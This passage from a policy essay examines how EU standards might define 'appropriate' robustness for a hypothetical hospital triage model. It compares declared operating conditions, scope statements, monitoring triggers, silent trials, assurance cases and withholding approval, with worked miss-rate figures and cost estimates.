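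The company also has to choose the right features. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists this as one of the main remaining difficulties and describes EASA's guidance on it as limited. If the triage company lists the abbreviations its model has learned, with their meanings, the fourth hospital can see that its "CP" means something different. If the company doesn't think to include abbreviations, every record from that hospital appears to lie inside the domain.

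Hospitals also have less freedom than airlines to stay within a domain. A pilot can wait for the fog to lift, but an emergency department can't turn away an 85-year-old because the model's domain ends at 80. Nurses would have to rank the older patients themselves and merge them into the model's queue, which may take more work than ranking everyone by hand.

### A statement of what nobody has tested

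A standard could also require providers to publish what their tests leave out. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes a "statement of evaluation scope" that lists the functions the provider has tested, the interactions it has not yet tested, and a schedule for further testing. NIST's voluntary framework includes a similar record of risks that organisations can't or won't measure, but they don't have to publish it.

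The schedule makes the statement more than a disclaimer, because a buyer can check in June whether the company has tested its model on very old patients as promised. The statement is also easy to write. However, the list of untested conditions could go on indefinitely, so a company could hide an important entry, such as "other record systems", among two hundred trivial ones.

The standard could set a fixed list of a dozen conditions and require every provider to mark each one "tested", with the result, or "not tested". A provider that admits what it hasn't tested would then no longer look riskier than a rival that knows just as little, because both would have to report on the same conditions.

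The usual objection is that nobody reads disclosures. In a 2014 paper, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. A hospital buying a triage model has more at stake and more staff than someone buying a program at home, but the interviews about the GovAI form suggest that public buyers often can't interpret technical answers. The statement would be more useful if it had consequences even when nobody reads it carefully. For example, an entry of "not tested" for the hospital's record system could oblige the supplier to run a local trial before anyone uses the rankings.

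### Monitoring with triggers

Bisconti and Galisai want standards to define what software can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing, and which changes require a formal reassessment, because a full evaluation after every change can be too expensive. The provider has to write down the rule for re-evaluation in advance. A company that sets the rule after seeing poor results will be tempted to explain them away.

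The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its product. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance allows changes that differ between clinical sites.

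The triage company could therefore seek approval once for a procedure that tunes the model on each hospital's past patients and releases the tuned version only if it passes a fixed test at that hospital. This would give local tuning a clear legal basis. The AI Act could allow something similar, because its definition of a "substantial modification" excludes changes that the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment.

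Monitoring has open problems of its own. On 30 September 2025 the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including which metrics work, where the data should come from, what should trigger a response, and how users' behaviour affects the results. By the time comments closed on 1 December 2025, the FDA had authorised more than a thousand such devices. A law that simply requires monitoring therefore leaves some of the hardest choices to the company.

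The strongest objection is that monitoring finds harm only after patients have suffered it. Suppose the fourth hospital treats 500 urgent patients a month, its doctors review a random 50 of them, and the model is suspended if there are four or more misses in a month.

| True miss rate | Chance of suspension each month | Average time to suspension | Urgent patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
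| 2% (acceptable) | 1.8% | A false alarm about every 56 months | Not applicable |
| 5% | 24% | 4.2 months | 104 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.3 months | 67 |

The milder fault does more harm in total because the doctors take longer to find it. A stricter trigger would catch it sooner but would also suspend more good models.

The hospital can avoid most of this harm by first running the model silently. The model ranks every patient, but nurses don't see the rankings and work as before. Doctors then check what the model would have missed. This is one way to carry out the staged release that Bisconti and Galisai recommend when nobody knows the right threshold. But a silent trial can't show how nurses respond to the rankings. It also can't show a feedback loop, because the rankings don't yet affect how long patients wait.

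### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that leads step by step from evidence to a claim about safety, so a critic can challenge any step. Operators of offshore oil platforms in British waters have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Bisconti and Galisai think the approach suits AI because engineers often can't explain a model's workings well enough to prove it is safe, so they must combine tests, statistics and reasoning. The provider would also state the remaining risk and revise the case whenever it retrained the model or the operating conditions changed.

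The triage company might claim that its model misses at most 2% of urgent patients at the fourth hospital. It could support this with three smaller claims: that the model misses at most 1% at the first three hospitals, that the different mix of patients adds no more than one percentage point, and that the same record means the same thing at every hospital. The company has good evidence for the first claim, but none for the third until someone asks the fourth hospital's nurses what they mean by "CP". A properly written assurance case has to state this third assumption, which an ordinary test report can omit.

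However, the company writes the case itself and needs it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors and partly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An assurance case therefore needs an assessor with the skill, time and independence to find its flaws. Bisconti and Galisai want a common template and vocabulary to make the assessor's work easier, but they expect these to need repeated trials across many products and sectors.

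### Thresholds by sector, methods in a repository

None of these designs sets a limit on missed patients. Tamponi and colleagues would move such decisions from general standards to sector-specific ones, and they divide robustness into two parts. "Robustness of what" is the aspect of performance that must hold steady. A video filter for children needs high precision, meaning nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks some harmless videos. For a shoplifting detector, more false alarms may be acceptable if it catches more thieves. "Robustness to what" is the set of changes the system must withstand, which depends on its use, data and type of model.

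Each sector would have a catalogue of these changes, with their causes and possible remedies. The catalogue for emergency triage could include new record systems, local shorthand and a different share of urgent patients. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers could propose new methods and report how well the existing ones worked. The repository would cover regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions.

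Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division. Their general standards would describe families of tests, with "hooks" where a sector's own standard, called a profile, inserts the pass marks. In their triage example, a clinical profile could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated levels of prevalence (the share of patients who are urgent). It could also require the model's confidence estimates to be reliable across demographic groups.

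The prevalence range matters because of label shift, a change in how common each outcome is. If a hospital also serves as a walk-in clinic, few of its patients may be urgent, and most of a good model's alarms can then be false. A profile could exclude such hospitals by covering only those where at least 10% of patients are urgent.

Tamponi and colleagues would let new methods enter the repository quickly but treat providers' contributions as "only informative" until an official update. The presumption of conformity would still rest on the standard, so a company could keep it by using the older test and would gain no extra legal protection by adopting a better one. Bisconti and Galisai's profiles could give a pass mark more legal force, but committees would have to write and update them. Neither proposal contains a figure for triage, but a committee that included emergency doctors would be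 better placed to choose one than a supplier's sales team. Rival suppliers would also have to meet the same figure.

In October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the 2012 rules on standardisation and speed up the process. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists slow adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software, among the current system's problems. The proposal sets clearer deadlines and would let companies use interim documents to support conformity while committees finish the full standard, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026). The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

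The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use common specifications, and treats them as a "targeted fallback measure". According to KAN's *Omnibus packages*, they are meant for cases where standards are missing or inadequate. A year earlier, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argued in *Common Specifications* (2025) that the Commission should use such specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases and through a transparent and inclusive process.

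Working faster would help with ordinary delays, but four years is still more than twice as long as SWE-bench Verified lasted before OpenAI abandoned it. If the Commission wrote its own robustness specification, it would lack a justified threshold, just as the committee does. The interim documents look more promising for an unsolved problem, if each has an expiry date. A provisional robustness test would then lapse unless someone could show that it still worked.

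### Withholding approval

A regulator can also refuse to approve a use until there is a method for showing it is safe. Aviation authorities assign software an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In the March 2024 issue of its concept paper, EASA said it would at first accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B, or the equivalent levels in air traffic management. Its reason was that ways of showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives "are not yet available".

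The limit is stricter for unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA would start at level D there because the methods are even less mature. It gives the example of generalisation bounds, which put a maximum on how much worse a model can do on new data than in training. EASA said it would revisit its limits as it gained experience. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the triage company may sell its model once the company judges the model's robustness "appropriate".

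ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, applies similar reasoning to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. An example is the system that stops a factory press when a hand enters it. The report sorts AI technologies into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
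- Class III: engineers know of no such methods.

The report also covers how directly the AI affects safety, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on one. The classes would fit hospital queues too, although the report doesn't cover them. A triage model for any hospital in Europe looks like Class III, but it might be Class II if every hospital first tested it on its own labelled patient data.

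A technical report contains no requirements, so Class III is only a warning. The report's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. If the final text keeps the three classes, a certifier could cite Class III as a reason to refuse a product.

Refusing approval prevents harm from bad systems but also delays good ones. If nurses working alone miss 5% of urgent patients and the model would miss 3%, a hospital with 500 urgent patients a month misses ten more people for every month it waits. Nobody can know the model's miss rate in advance, so the regulator can't simply approve the better option. EASA reduces the harm from delay by admitting machine learning to less critical uses first, although a system that works well in those uses may still fail in more demanding ones.

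### Two versions of the triage requirement

A sector standard that relied on declared operating conditions could spell out Article 15's "appropriate level" of robustness as follows:

> The provider shall list the age groups, record systems and abbreviations on which it has tested the system, and state the miss rate for each age group and record system. The system shall leave every patient outside these conditions for staff to rank.

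A version based on monitoring, with a silent trial first, might read:

> The provider shall run the system at the site without showing staff its rankings until independent doctors have reviewed 500 urgent cases. Staff may use the rankings only if the system missed at most 15 of those cases. Doctors shall then review 50 urgent cases each month, and the system shall be suspended if it misses four or more.

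A model that misses 2% of urgent patients would pass the silent trial about 95% of the time, while one that misses 5% would pass about 2% of the time.

| What the fourth hospital wants to know | Declared conditions | Silent trial and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company tested our record system? | Yes or no, before purchase | Yes, once the trial ends |
| Will the model rank our oldest patients? | Only if the company tested that age group | Yes, and the trial includes them |
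| Does "CP" mean the same here? | The hospital can compare the list with its own usage | Not directly, but resulting misses count against the model |
| What is the miss rate here? | Unknown | Probably 1% to 4%, if the model misses 10 of 500 |
| Will it stay that low? | Unknown | Monthly reviews will eventually show a large rise |

The declaration gives the hospital less information than the trial, but sooner, and one document serves every buyer. The hospital could use it to reject an unsuitable product before paying for a trial. The trial comes much closer to answering the doctors' question because it measures the outcome in their own department. Someone still has to justify the choice of 15 misses as its limit.

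### Cost to small firms and small hospitals

The designs distribute costs differently. A quality system or an assurance case costs a small company almost as much to set up as it costs a large one, but the large company can spread the expense over more customers. A 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These costs could keep a start-up with ten employees out of the market.

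Sector standards and a shared repository could lower these costs, since small suppliers would no longer have to invent and defend their own tests. Large companies might still shape the tests to suit their own products. In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the small-business group SBS and two allied organisations call for small firms to have a stronger voice in the new system.

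The silent trial costs roughly the same at every site, so the cost per patient is highest at small hospitals. If two doctors spend ten minutes each on 500 cases, the review takes about 167 hours, or about €17,000 at €100 an hour. A hospital with 50 urgent patients a month would need ten months to complete the trial, unless it could use past records. Several small hospitals could pool their cases and finish sooner, but the combined miss rate could look acceptable even if the system failed at one of them.
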